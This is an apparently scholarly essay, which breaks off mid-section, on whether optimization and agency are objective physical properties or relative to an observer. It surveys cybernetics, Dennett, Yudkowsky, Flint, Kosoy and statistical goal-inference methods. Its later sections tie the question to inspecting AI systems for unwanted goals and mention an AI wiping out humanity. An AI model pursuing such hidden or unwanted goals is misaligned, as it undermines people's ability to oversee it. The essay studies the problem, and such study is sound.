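# Are optimization and agency objective physical properties or relative to an observer?

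## The question and the older positions on purpose and agency

People who study agents use "optimization" to mean steering the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Biologists, engineers, philosophers and AI researchers all describe systems in these terms, but they disagree about what makes such a description true. Some hold that optimizing is something a physical system does regardless of who observes it, much as a copper wire conducts electricity. Others hold that calling something an agent is a way of describing it, and that the description is justified if it predicts the system's behavior well.

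Most people would say that a chess program is trying to win and that a stone falling from a ledge isn't trying to do anything, and they would hesitate over a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off. Yet all three cases end, fairly reliably, in a particular kind of state: the stone on the ground, the room near twenty degrees, the opponent in checkmate. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, pairs a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum coming to rest, and remarks that people readily tell such cases apart. It is harder to say what the difference is. It might lie in how the system responds to interference, in what goes on inside it, or in how it came to exist, or there may be no difference except in which description helps us.

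### What "relative to an observer" can mean

People who say that agency is relative to an observer may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest claim is that agency is *frame-dependent*, meaning that it has a value only once someone fixes a frame. Velocity works this way. A seated passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her velocity isn't subjective, because everyone who uses the same frame and measures correctly gets the same number. For agency, the frame consists of the choices an observer makes before assessing anything, such as where the system ends and which variables describe it.

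A different claim, *capacity-dependence*, is that an observer's judgment of whether a system is an optimizer or an agent depends on what the observer knows and can compute. For example, an enciphered letter looks like random characters to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can read it as an order for shoes. The readers disagree because one knows more than the other, and sharing the key would end the disagreement.

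*Instrumentalism*, the most radical of the three, holds that there is no fact about purpose or agency beyond the usefulness of the description. Similarly, the Summer Triangle, three bright stars at very different distances from Earth, helps people find their way around the night sky, but a chart that leaves it out is not wrong about the stars.

### Purpose as feedback

The founding paper of the modern debate is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then asked what purpose is in machines and animals. They proposed to answer by looking only at an object's inputs and outputs and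 ignoring its internal structure.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because its movement is orderly but heads toward no final condition. Neither is a gun's, because people can use a gun for a purpose but can equally fire it at random. The behaviour of a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful.

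Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour teleological when it runs on negative feedback, meaning that the object's distance from the goal at each moment controls what it does next. When a homing torpedo veers left, the signal from the target shifts and the torpedo corrects its course. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because it is over before any new signal could alter it. As evidence that feedback matters in animals too, Rosenblueth and colleagues point to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, much as a badly damped machine overshoots its target by more each time.

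The stone fails an early test in this scheme because it supplies none of the energy for its fall. The thermostat is a textbook case of feedback. The chess program is harder to classify because checkmate is a final condition but hardly a correlation in time or space with another object.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague. They replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact: we choose to drink, and the muscles follow. That covers people and perhaps animals, but it doesn't settle whether the torpedo's purpose depends on the observer. Feedback looks more objective, but their definition of it also relies on an interpreter. They define the error as the gap between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", and somebody has to pick that final state before there is an error to measure.

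The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticized the definitions one by one. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever things around it move, so the first definition already depends on the frame of reference. This flaw is not fatal by itself, because the requirement that the object supply the energy would still stop a motionless rock from counting as purposeful. Taylor's more damaging objection was that it is hard to identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly bringing in the purposes of the people who made or use it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that he objected to nearly everything in the paper. They also widened the class of purposeful things to include passive objects such as a compass needle, which I think most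 readers would agree made it harder to exclude the rock.

Later writers tried to repair the account. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who required a goal-directed system to reach its goal from many starting points and by different routes, and to compensate for disturbances along the way. The regulation of water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent, meets these requirements. A marble in a bowl seems to meet them too, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back after a nudge. Nagel excluded the marble with a further condition meant to rule out the results of simple physical law, but Okasha finds this condition "somewhat obscure". He also questions the method. Nagel and his opponents tested their definitions against a list of clear cases, which assumes that goal-directedness is a real kind of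 thing in nature and that they could recognise it. If people instead project goals onto organisms, their agreement about the list shows only that they project goals in the same way.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) starts from the person making the prediction, and asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. A player who takes the *physical stance* works out the moves from the machine's exact physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but it involves far too many variables, so in practice people use it only for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged machine will do nothing. A player who takes the *design stance* assumes that the machine works as its makers intended, and follows the steps of its program. A player who takes the *intentional stance* treats the machine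 as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out the best move given its goals and information, and predicts that move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left their opponents with the intentional stance.

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to predict it, and that the choice of stance is pragmatic. This sounds like instrumentalism, a reading that Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, admitted he had invited and set out to discourage. He argued that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed if we did is a perfectly objective matter.

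Dennett considers the objection that if predictive success is enough for having beliefs and desires, a lectern might qualify. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that the stance gives us nothing new here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. The same goes for a stone that "wants" to reach the ground. He does allow the thermostat a handful of very thin beliefs. They are thin because one could attach the same device to a water tank, and its states would then concern the water level. A system with many senses and many ways of acting fits far fewer surroundings, so far fewer readings of its states will work. For Dennett, the difference between the thermostat and the human being is enormous, but only one of degree.

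A harder worry is that an engineer who understands the thermostat completely has no need to call it an agent. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this worry to people by imagining Martians who could predict us particle by particle. If agency is capacity-dependent, we would be agents only to observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett rejects this view. He points out that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares, countless other finger movements and vocal vibrations would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who predicted the actual movements without seeing that the others were equivalent would have missed something real.

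Such powerful Martians could discover the equivalence by physics alone, by computing what would have happened had the broker dialled with another finger. This counts against Dennett's stronger remark that the patterns are describable only from the intentional stance. But it supports the claim that matters here, because a pattern that two such different methods can find is hardly a by-product of human limitations.

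### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what makes a pattern real using a grid of 900 dots, each black or white. You can always transmit the grid by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form neat black bars, you can send a much shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". Dennett says a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

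The definition tolerates a lot of noise. If a random quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, listing the 225 exceptions by position, at about 10 bits each, would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 bits of the plain list. But an efficient code for exceptions that occur at a rate p needs only about H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot. For p = 1/4 that is 0.81, or some 730 bits for the grid, leaving about 170 bits to describe the pattern. At p = 1/2 the noise has erased the bars, and the code saves nothing.

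Dennett then turns to an example closer to an agent, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. That rule is the whole physics of this world, and nothing in it is hidden. Some shapes persist and travel. A five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it in four ticks. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer from parts like these, and that computer could play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about ten trillion cells.

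An observer of that grid could predict its future without error by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who guessed that the dots were playing chess could instead work out White's best move and predict the next large configuration in her head. Her prediction could be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. But it takes far less computation, and the availability of this shortcut is a fact about the grid.

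So far this supports realism, but the same data may hold more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and both get rich. They then interpret a person, Ella, by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their accounts mostly agree but sometimes predict different actions, even on a matter of life and death, and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. There may be no further fact about which of them has found what Ella really believes. Dennett grants that the choice between the patterns "would indeed be up to the observer".

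The philosopher Donald Davidson more or less treated this as frame-dependence, comparing rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed, because Fahrenheit and Celsius readings convert into each other and always give the same prediction about whether water will freeze, whereas Jones and Brown place different bets. He therefore holds that each pattern's existence and predictive success are objective, but that there may be no answer to which pattern gives the person's real beliefs. He did say in 1981 that such ties are practically negligible for systems as complex as human beings, for the same reason that a long enciphered text rarely has two sensible solutions.

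The test compares descriptions of a given body of data, but he says little about how the observer should choose what to record, such as dots, finger movements or chess moves. The length of the shortest description also depends on the language. A standard theorem of information theory limits this effect, since switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length by at most a constant, whatever the data. That constant hardly matters for a chess player of ten trillion cells, but it could decide the result for a thermostat, whose whole record takes few bits to list.

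### Purpose fixed by history

Dennett says the intentional stance works on people because evolution designed them to want what they ought to want. Another philosophical tradition bases purpose entirely on this kind of history. In the 1970s, Larry Wright argued that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there, and in the 1980s Ruth Millikan worked out a detailed version in terms of selection. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why hearts exist today. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is hard to explain from behaviour alone. On this view, function doesn't depend on an observer's stance, because it is fixed by past events.

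Function in this sense is not quite the same as a goal. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they track the intensity of the light, so constant light is the goal of the behaviour. Wright took its function to be a steady oxygen supply, but Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. In either case, natural selection favoured the behaviour for a benefit other than the constant light the animal tracks. Evolutionary history also leaves some choice in assigning functions. Okasha notes that when a behaviour leads to one result and that result leads to a further benefit, singling out "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

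The best-known objection to the historical account uses a thought experiment from Davidson (1987), in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy greets the man's friends and pumps blood with something just like a heart. But it has no ancestors and no history of selection, so on the historical account its heart has no function and its movements have no purpose. Millikan accepts this conclusion, arguing that a theory of natural kinds need not respect intuitions about freak accidents. Her reply is consistent, but a notion of purpose that separates the man from his copy cannot help predict what either will do, because they will behave identically in identical circumstances.

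### What depends on the answer

Anyone building a theory of agents needs to know what its theorems are about. If agency is frame-dependent, they can state the frame and work out which results hold in every frame, as physicists do in mechanics. If instrumentalism is right, a theorem about agents covers only systems that somebody finds it useful to describe as agents, and it guarantees nothing about a system that another description fits better.

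The question is more pressing for someone checking an AI system for unwanted goals. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that shoots at blue objects and seems to want to rid the world of them. When it is put in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it repeatedly shoots at the hologram and ignores the projector. Its earlier behavior had fitted both "It wants less blue in the world" and "it fires when its camera registers blue". If the problem is only capacity-dependence, inspectors with better instruments will be able to tell which description to trust. Later work, such as Orseau and colleagues' statistical version of Dennett's stances and Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agents, is based on this hope. If the problem is frame-dependence, two inspectors who draw the system's boundary differently can reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.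 And if the inspectors are in the position of Jones and Brown, they may agree on every test they have run and still disagree about what the system will do when it matters most, with nothing to settle the disagreement.

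## Definitions based on physical outcomes: Yudkowsky and Flint

We can avoid arguing about what the blue-shooting robot wants by looking at what happens to the world around it. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target the final outcome hits. AI safety researcher Alex Flint asks whether a system reaches the same end state from many starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way.

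### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would give you a working vehicle, so its designers hit a very small target. To put a number on this, you give each possible outcome a weight and rank the outcomes by the preferences of whatever did the optimizing. Optimization power is then

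OP = −log₂(share of the total weight on outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

Suppose a process reaches the fourth best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes. Four outcomes are at least that good, so it scores −log₂(4/1,024) = 8 bits. If you reverse the ranking, the same outcome becomes the 1,021st best and scores about 0.004 bits. If you keep the ranking but record only a "hit" (one of the top four) or a "miss", and weight these two equally, a hit scores 1 bit. The score drops from 8 bits to 1 because the observer has changed the weights. Merging outcomes would not lower the score by itself, since a hit that kept the combined weight of its four outcomes would still score 8 bits.

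Yudkowsky openly describes the result as an improbability "relative to a measure and a preference ordering", where a measure is a rule for weighting sets of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) interprets the weights as what you would expect if there were no optimizer, so the bits express how surprised you should be. If you don't know the preferences, you infer them from some of the evidence and use them to predict the rest. As in Dennett's test for patterns, stating the process's preferences must shorten the full account of what it does. This rules out the claim that some mind wanted exactly the string that came up in 30 coin flips, since stating that preference takes as long as listing the flips.

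Yudkowsky adds that we should call something an optimizer only if we have no better description that avoids talk of optimization. He calls this "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one", because a powerful enough mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine. So the decision to call something an optimizer depends on the observer's capacity to model it, whereas the number of bits depends on the frame. But he thinks the consequences are real however we describe the system. If an AI wipes out humanity, he points out, it doesn't help to insist that the AI was merely mechanical.

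The choice of weights caused a long argument in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposals like this one. If a room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without a robot, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. One commenter objected that anyone who fully understood the robot would expect a tidy room and so would see no optimization. The reply was that the 11 bits compare the room with the robot to the room without it, and you can run that comparison as an experiment. This answers the objection about knowledge, but somebody still has to decide what "without the robot" means, because an empty room and a room with a person in it give different baselines.

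Another commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores are hugely different because the formula measures only how high the outcome ranks.

### Kosoy's measure of agency

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy applies a similar idea to policies, and tries to take the choice of goal and weights away from the observer. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, considers several closely related formulas. In one version, you draw a policy at random from a *simplicity prior*, which makes policies with short programs more likely. You then ask how often the random policy would do at least as well as the actual one:

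agency = max over U and ζ of [−log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well) − K(U, ζ)].

Here U is a utility function, ζ is a prior over environments, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies both. If you fix U and ζ, the first term is Yudkowsky's formula with policies in place of outcomes. The second term penalizes far-fetched goals. It prevents a system from scoring highly just because someone says it wants to do precisely what it does. A utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour takes about as many bits to specify as the behaviour itself, so the penalty cancels the score.

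As with Dennett's patterns, the choice of programming language hardly matters for very agentic systems but can determine the result for simple ones, and Kosoy says there is no canonical way to give a rock a utility function. A reader pointed out that a short program that searches exhaustively for the best action may optimize very well, but its score can't be much higher than its length. Kosoy agreed, called this version a toy model, and said a realistic one would also have to count computing time.

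### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to preferences. Such a system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, its basin of attraction, to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. If you overwrite x while the program is running, the next steps move it back toward the answer. Most programs would crash or print something wrong after a change like that.

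The program Flint prints doesn't reach √2 from every starting number the computer can represent, although he says it does. Each step multiplies the guess by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2). A positive guess below about 15.9 reaches √2, and a negative guess of the same size reaches −√2. A guess of exactly zero stays where it is, and any guess larger than about 22.4 in magnitude diverges. The mistake is easy to fix, and it counts in favour of Flint's approach because it shows that you can be wrong about the basin once you have chosen the variables and the target.

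Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how far you can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching it.

Under Flint's definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, but only a weak one. Nagel worked hard to exclude the marble in a bowl, whereas Flint includes such cases at the low end of a scale. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot will lift the ball over it. The system also becomes dual, and it becomes retargetable because flipping a few bits in the robot's memory may make it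 carry the ball to the top instead.

A tree is also robust, since it can recover from the loss of a branch and even regrow from a stump. It differs in that no part of it optimizes the rest, and giving it a new target would require editing the DNA in all its cells. A satellite fails the test because it does not return to its old orbit after a push.

Flint considers two harder cases from Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher. The first is a bottle cap, which some definitions would count as an optimizer because it keeps water in a small region of space. Under Flint's definition it isn't one, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The second is the liver of someone who is trying to make money. The person would earn nothing without it, so one could ask whether the liver is optimizing for income. Flint thinks this question is a mistake, like asking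 whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He proposes dropping the word "optimizer" and asking only whether the whole system, here the person and the economy, is an optimizing system.

Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it keeps the body's chemistry stable, but not an optimizer of income. This seems right, and it shows a drawback of Flint's definition. People often need to know about one part of a system, such as an AI model in a company full of people and software, and Kenton and colleagues later complained that Flint's definition does not locate the agent.

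### What the observer still chooses

Flint's definition removes the boundary between optimizer and world, but it still requires one around the whole system. An engineer's comments on the essay, passed on by a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, showed how much the classification depends on that boundary. Air resistance slowly drags a low satellite down, so relative to the target "scorched junk on the ground" it is an optimizing system much like the ball. If it has thrusters that hold it in its orbit, it optimizes for the orbit instead, and air resistance becomes the disturbance. The engineer also found it arbitrary that Flint made the bottle's basin the same as its target. If the basin includes water outside the bottle, the classification depends on how the system behaves. A cap that let water in but not out would make it an optimizing system, while an ordinary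 cap would not, however anyone defines the basin and the target.

The target must also be small compared with the basin, which requires a way to measure size. For a program that only sets an 8-bit variable to zero, the target is one state in 256. If the variable has 64 bits, the target is one state in about 18 billion billion, and the program looks like a far more powerful optimizer even though it does the same trivial job.

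A target's size can't usefully be measured by weighting each state by how often the system itself ends up there. A good optimizer nearly always ends up in its target, so its target would count as enormous.

### Why the target cannot shrink in a closed system

Flint wants to study complete, physically closed systems, down to their atoms, so that nothing outside can be doing the work. In classical mechanics, that conflicts with the demand for a small target. The exact state of a mechanical system is a point in *phase space*, which has an axis for every position and every momentum. Each position q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum p at the rate −∂H/∂q, where H is the total energy. The net spreading of this flow is

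∂/∂q(∂H/∂p) + ∂/∂p(−∂H/∂q) = 0.

This gives Liouville's theorem: a set of states may change shape as it evolves, but its volume stays the same. If every state in a basin has moved into the target, the target must be at least as large as the basin.

Daniel C argues in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that an agent can force only part of the world into a narrow range of states, because different exact states must stay different. To do this, the agent must release heat into the surroundings or fill its own memory with a record of how things were. The exception is when the agent already holds information about that part of the world, which it can use to erase the duplicate information there without adding entropy anywhere.

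The two ways of counting give opposite results for the ball in the valley. In the ball's own phase space, friction shrinks the volume of possible states as the ball settles. But a 100-gram ball that rolls down one metre gives off about a joule of heat, which at room temperature adds some 3 × 10²⁰ bits of entropy to the ball and the ground. Narrowing the ball's position from anywhere in a ten-metre valley to one square centimetre removes only about 20 bits. Arrangements of atoms with the ball at the bottom therefore vastly outnumber those with it up the slope.

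Flint uses this reasoning to deny that the universe is an optimizing system, or to call it an extremely weak one. The universe drifts toward equilibrium, but equilibrium states make up nearly all of its possible states. The same is true of a ball in a sealed valley, so it should not count as an optimizing system either. A commenter made a similar point about a mushroom growing in a closed box. The tree example is also in doubt. Flint says that arrangements containing a full-grown tree are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of the atoms, but his definition requires comparing them with the basin, which contains only arrangements with a viable tree or seed.

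He considers two refinements to address a different problem, which is that every sealed system eventually runs down. The first is to judge the system only up to a certain time, but this doesn't help here because Liouville's theorem holds at every moment. The second is to supply power from outside. Opening the system removes the obstacle posed by Liouville's theorem, provided that waste heat can leave, but then somebody has to decide what counts as part of the system.

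The usual solution is coarse-graining. If you describe the valley by the ball's position and velocity and ignore the atoms in the ground, many starting states do lead to one final state. Physicists have looked for ways to make coarse-graining less arbitrary. *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024) does without the usual division of phase space into cells, and proves that the distribution converges to equilibrium when the dynamics mix states thoroughly enough. This doesn't solve Flint's problem, because at equilibrium the probability is spread evenly over all states of the same energy.

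Once you have chosen the variables, however, much of the remaining arbitrariness goes away. Mathematicians use a measure to define an attractor, but *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) explains that they need it only to ignore sets of size zero. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) adds that whether an attractor exists, and which set it is, does not depend on which measure they use. So two observers who both track the ball's position and velocity will agree on where it settles, even if they measure area differently. They may still disagree about how much optimization took place. With the tree, they may disagree about whether there was any, because the set of full-grown trees has a nonzero size, which they have to compare with the size of the basin.

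### Attractors, learning and one-step solvers

In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy objected that Flint had redescribed the attractor, a familiar idea in mathematics. She thought that even his clause about disturbances was redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin can't, by definition, stop it from reaching the target. Flint had acknowledged the connection to attractors in the essay, but he handled it loosely. He first used a satellite in orbit as an example of a system with no target, then listed the same satellite as an example of a limit cycle, which is a kind of attractor.

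Kosoy's more important complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. In her view, an agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming fall into the same category as dangerous AI, although they call for very different solutions. Flint conceded something similar when a commenter asked whether a galaxy with a large black hole is optimizing for a larger black hole. He said it is, and that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

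The commenter also wanted to replace the target set with a ranking of states, since someone who wants to travel as fast as possible isn't heading for any particular state. Flint worried that this would make everything an optimizing system, because you can always invent a ranking that a system happens to move up. A target set is harder to invent after the fact. For example, the positions where bouncing billiard balls stop don't qualify as a target set, because if you nudge one ball mid-roll, the balls will stop somewhere else.

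John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Flint's definition requires a process in time. A program can minimize a suitable function by solving algebraically for the point where its slope is zero, without ever having a rough answer that it improves. Flint found the case fascinating but asked why the need for time should count against his definition. Wentworth answered that a problem such as "find the x that makes f(x) smallest" does not involve time, so it would be surprising if the solution had to involve it.

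The two also discussed direct methods that contain a loop, such as the quadratic formula, which requires a square root that computers usually find by repeated improvement. Wentworth pointed out that the loop then optimizes a subproblem rather than the problem the user cares about. A method with no such loop fails Flint's test, because it will return a wrong answer if you corrupt a value halfway through. This makes the test less useful for assessing AI. Flint says that a neural network that recognizes faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system, and a network that produced a brilliant plan in a single pass would not be one either, unless you counted whatever carries out the plan as part of the system.

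### Optimization as compression

In a 2021 essay, Wentworth proposed that optimizing the world means making it easier to describe under a particular model. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* formalizes this by turning the utility function u into a probability model, in which each outcome x has a probability proportional to 2^u(x). An efficient code uses −log₂ p(x) bits for an outcome of probability p(x), so outcomes with high utility get short descriptions.

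If four outcomes have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 1, the model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so their descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Each length is 4 minus the outcome's utility. Maximizing expected utility therefore also minimizes expected description length, whatever the utility function.

The review accepts the equivalence but doubts that it gives a useful measure of optimization, because the bits saved are just units of utility. Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but makes each improvement save ten times as many bits. One commenter suggested that the scale for a real system might be set by how strongly it favours better options over worse ones, but nobody could say how to find that scale.

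The goal is also still present, but it is now inside the model, and a different model can reverse the conclusion. For example, a librarian who reshelves books by author makes the shelves easier to describe for someone whose code is designed for alphabetical order, and harder for someone whose code is designed for books grouped by colour.

### Attempts to repair the definition

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) accepts that the observer must supply both the ranking and the weights. Altair imagines dropping probes on a foggy planet. They all roll toward the same few spots, which is surprising until you learn that the surface is covered in craters. How much optimization you find depends on whether you compare the result with what you would expect on an unknown landscape or on a cratered one. Altair concludes that "there's not always a clear, objective way to measure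 optimization".

Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, says in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of optimization has won acceptance. The group is willing to count simple attractors as optimizers and treat agents as a more interesting subclass. It also suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a system's path. This would fit physical systems that behave purposefully for a while, even though they eventually spread out over all the states available to them.

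A more ambitious repair replaces the observer's weights with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair proposed that a system is objectively being optimized when this length falls, though he added that he was still working through the mathematics. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. But on this proposal, freezing water always counts as optimization, and shuffling a new deck of cards counts as the opposite, even though the dealer wants the deck well shuffled.

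Daniel C uses the same quantity for a narrower purpose. He argues that an agent's capacity to optimize depends on how much free memory it has. The agent can make room by compressing the memory's contents only if they are compressible, whatever an onlooker believes about them. This is a good argument that the *capacity* to optimize is objective, or nearly so, since the choice of programming language makes only a small difference. But the theory still starts from a coarse-grained description of the system, and it limits how much an agent can optimize without specifying what the agent is optimizing for.

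## Inferring goals from behaviour and from internal states

The obvious way to start working out what a system is optimizing for is to look at its behaviour. *Coherence arguments* show that if a system's choices don't fit any utility function, some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. These arguments alone don't establish that any sufficiently capable system must be pursuing goals, though they can seem to.

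AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that you can always choose a function that rates the system's actual history above every other history. For example, a dripping tap maximizes a function that gives 1 to that exact series of drips and 0 to everything else. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still describe a pressure toward having goals. But that doesn't help someone looking at one particular system. To learn anything from its behaviour, the observer has to restrict the goals under consideration or penalize complicated ones, as Kosoy does.

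### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned two of Dennett's stances into a statistical comparison. A *device* description links inputs directly to outputs, for example "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. There are many possible descriptions of each kind, so Orseau and colleagues combine each kind into a *mixture*, a weighted average of their predictions. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

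P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture gave to the observed actions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its last move, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows how badly each mixture predicted several paths, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Lower is better.

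| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the gap of about 6.9 nats means that the agent mixture gave the path over 900 times the probability that the device mixture did. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the blue balloon was so hard to reach that the agent description still fit better. A weakness of the calculation is that it has no option for "neither". Bayes' rule gave the random path a 92% probability of "device", even though both mixtures predicted the path worse than giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter,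 which would have produced a loss of 138.6 nats.

The observer's priors can reverse the result. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. When the agent mixture contained only agents that stick to one goal, it scored 92.1 nats against 64.5 for devices (lower is better), which made the path almost certainly a device's. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3, which made the same path almost certainly an agent's.

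The observer's computing power matters too. An observer with unlimited computing time could consider every possible device program and give shorter programs more weight. One of these programs contains a general planner, which takes a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by including the planner, which adds a fixed length to the program. That fixed length limits how much better the agent description can be than the device description. This is close to Nozick's worry about the Martians.

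Orseau and colleagues suggest restoring the distinction by also penalizing device programs for computing time. But the agent descriptions still incur no penalty for planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose, for example, doubling the penalty for a goal's length, though nothing in the theory dictates that factor. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. In the terms used earlier, it is capacity-dependent as well as frame-dependent.

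### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better you can predict a system's decisions by supposing it is pursuing a certain goal. You choose which variables are the decisions and what the goal might be about. For each level of success at the goal, you find the most random policy that reaches that level, so that you assume nothing else about the system. The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is how much better the best of these policies predicts its decisions than uniform guessing does.

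Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1. The most random policies have the form

P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues cheese. The best predictor has β = ln 2, which gives exactly 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing uniformly gets ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding cheese is just as useful a hypothesis.

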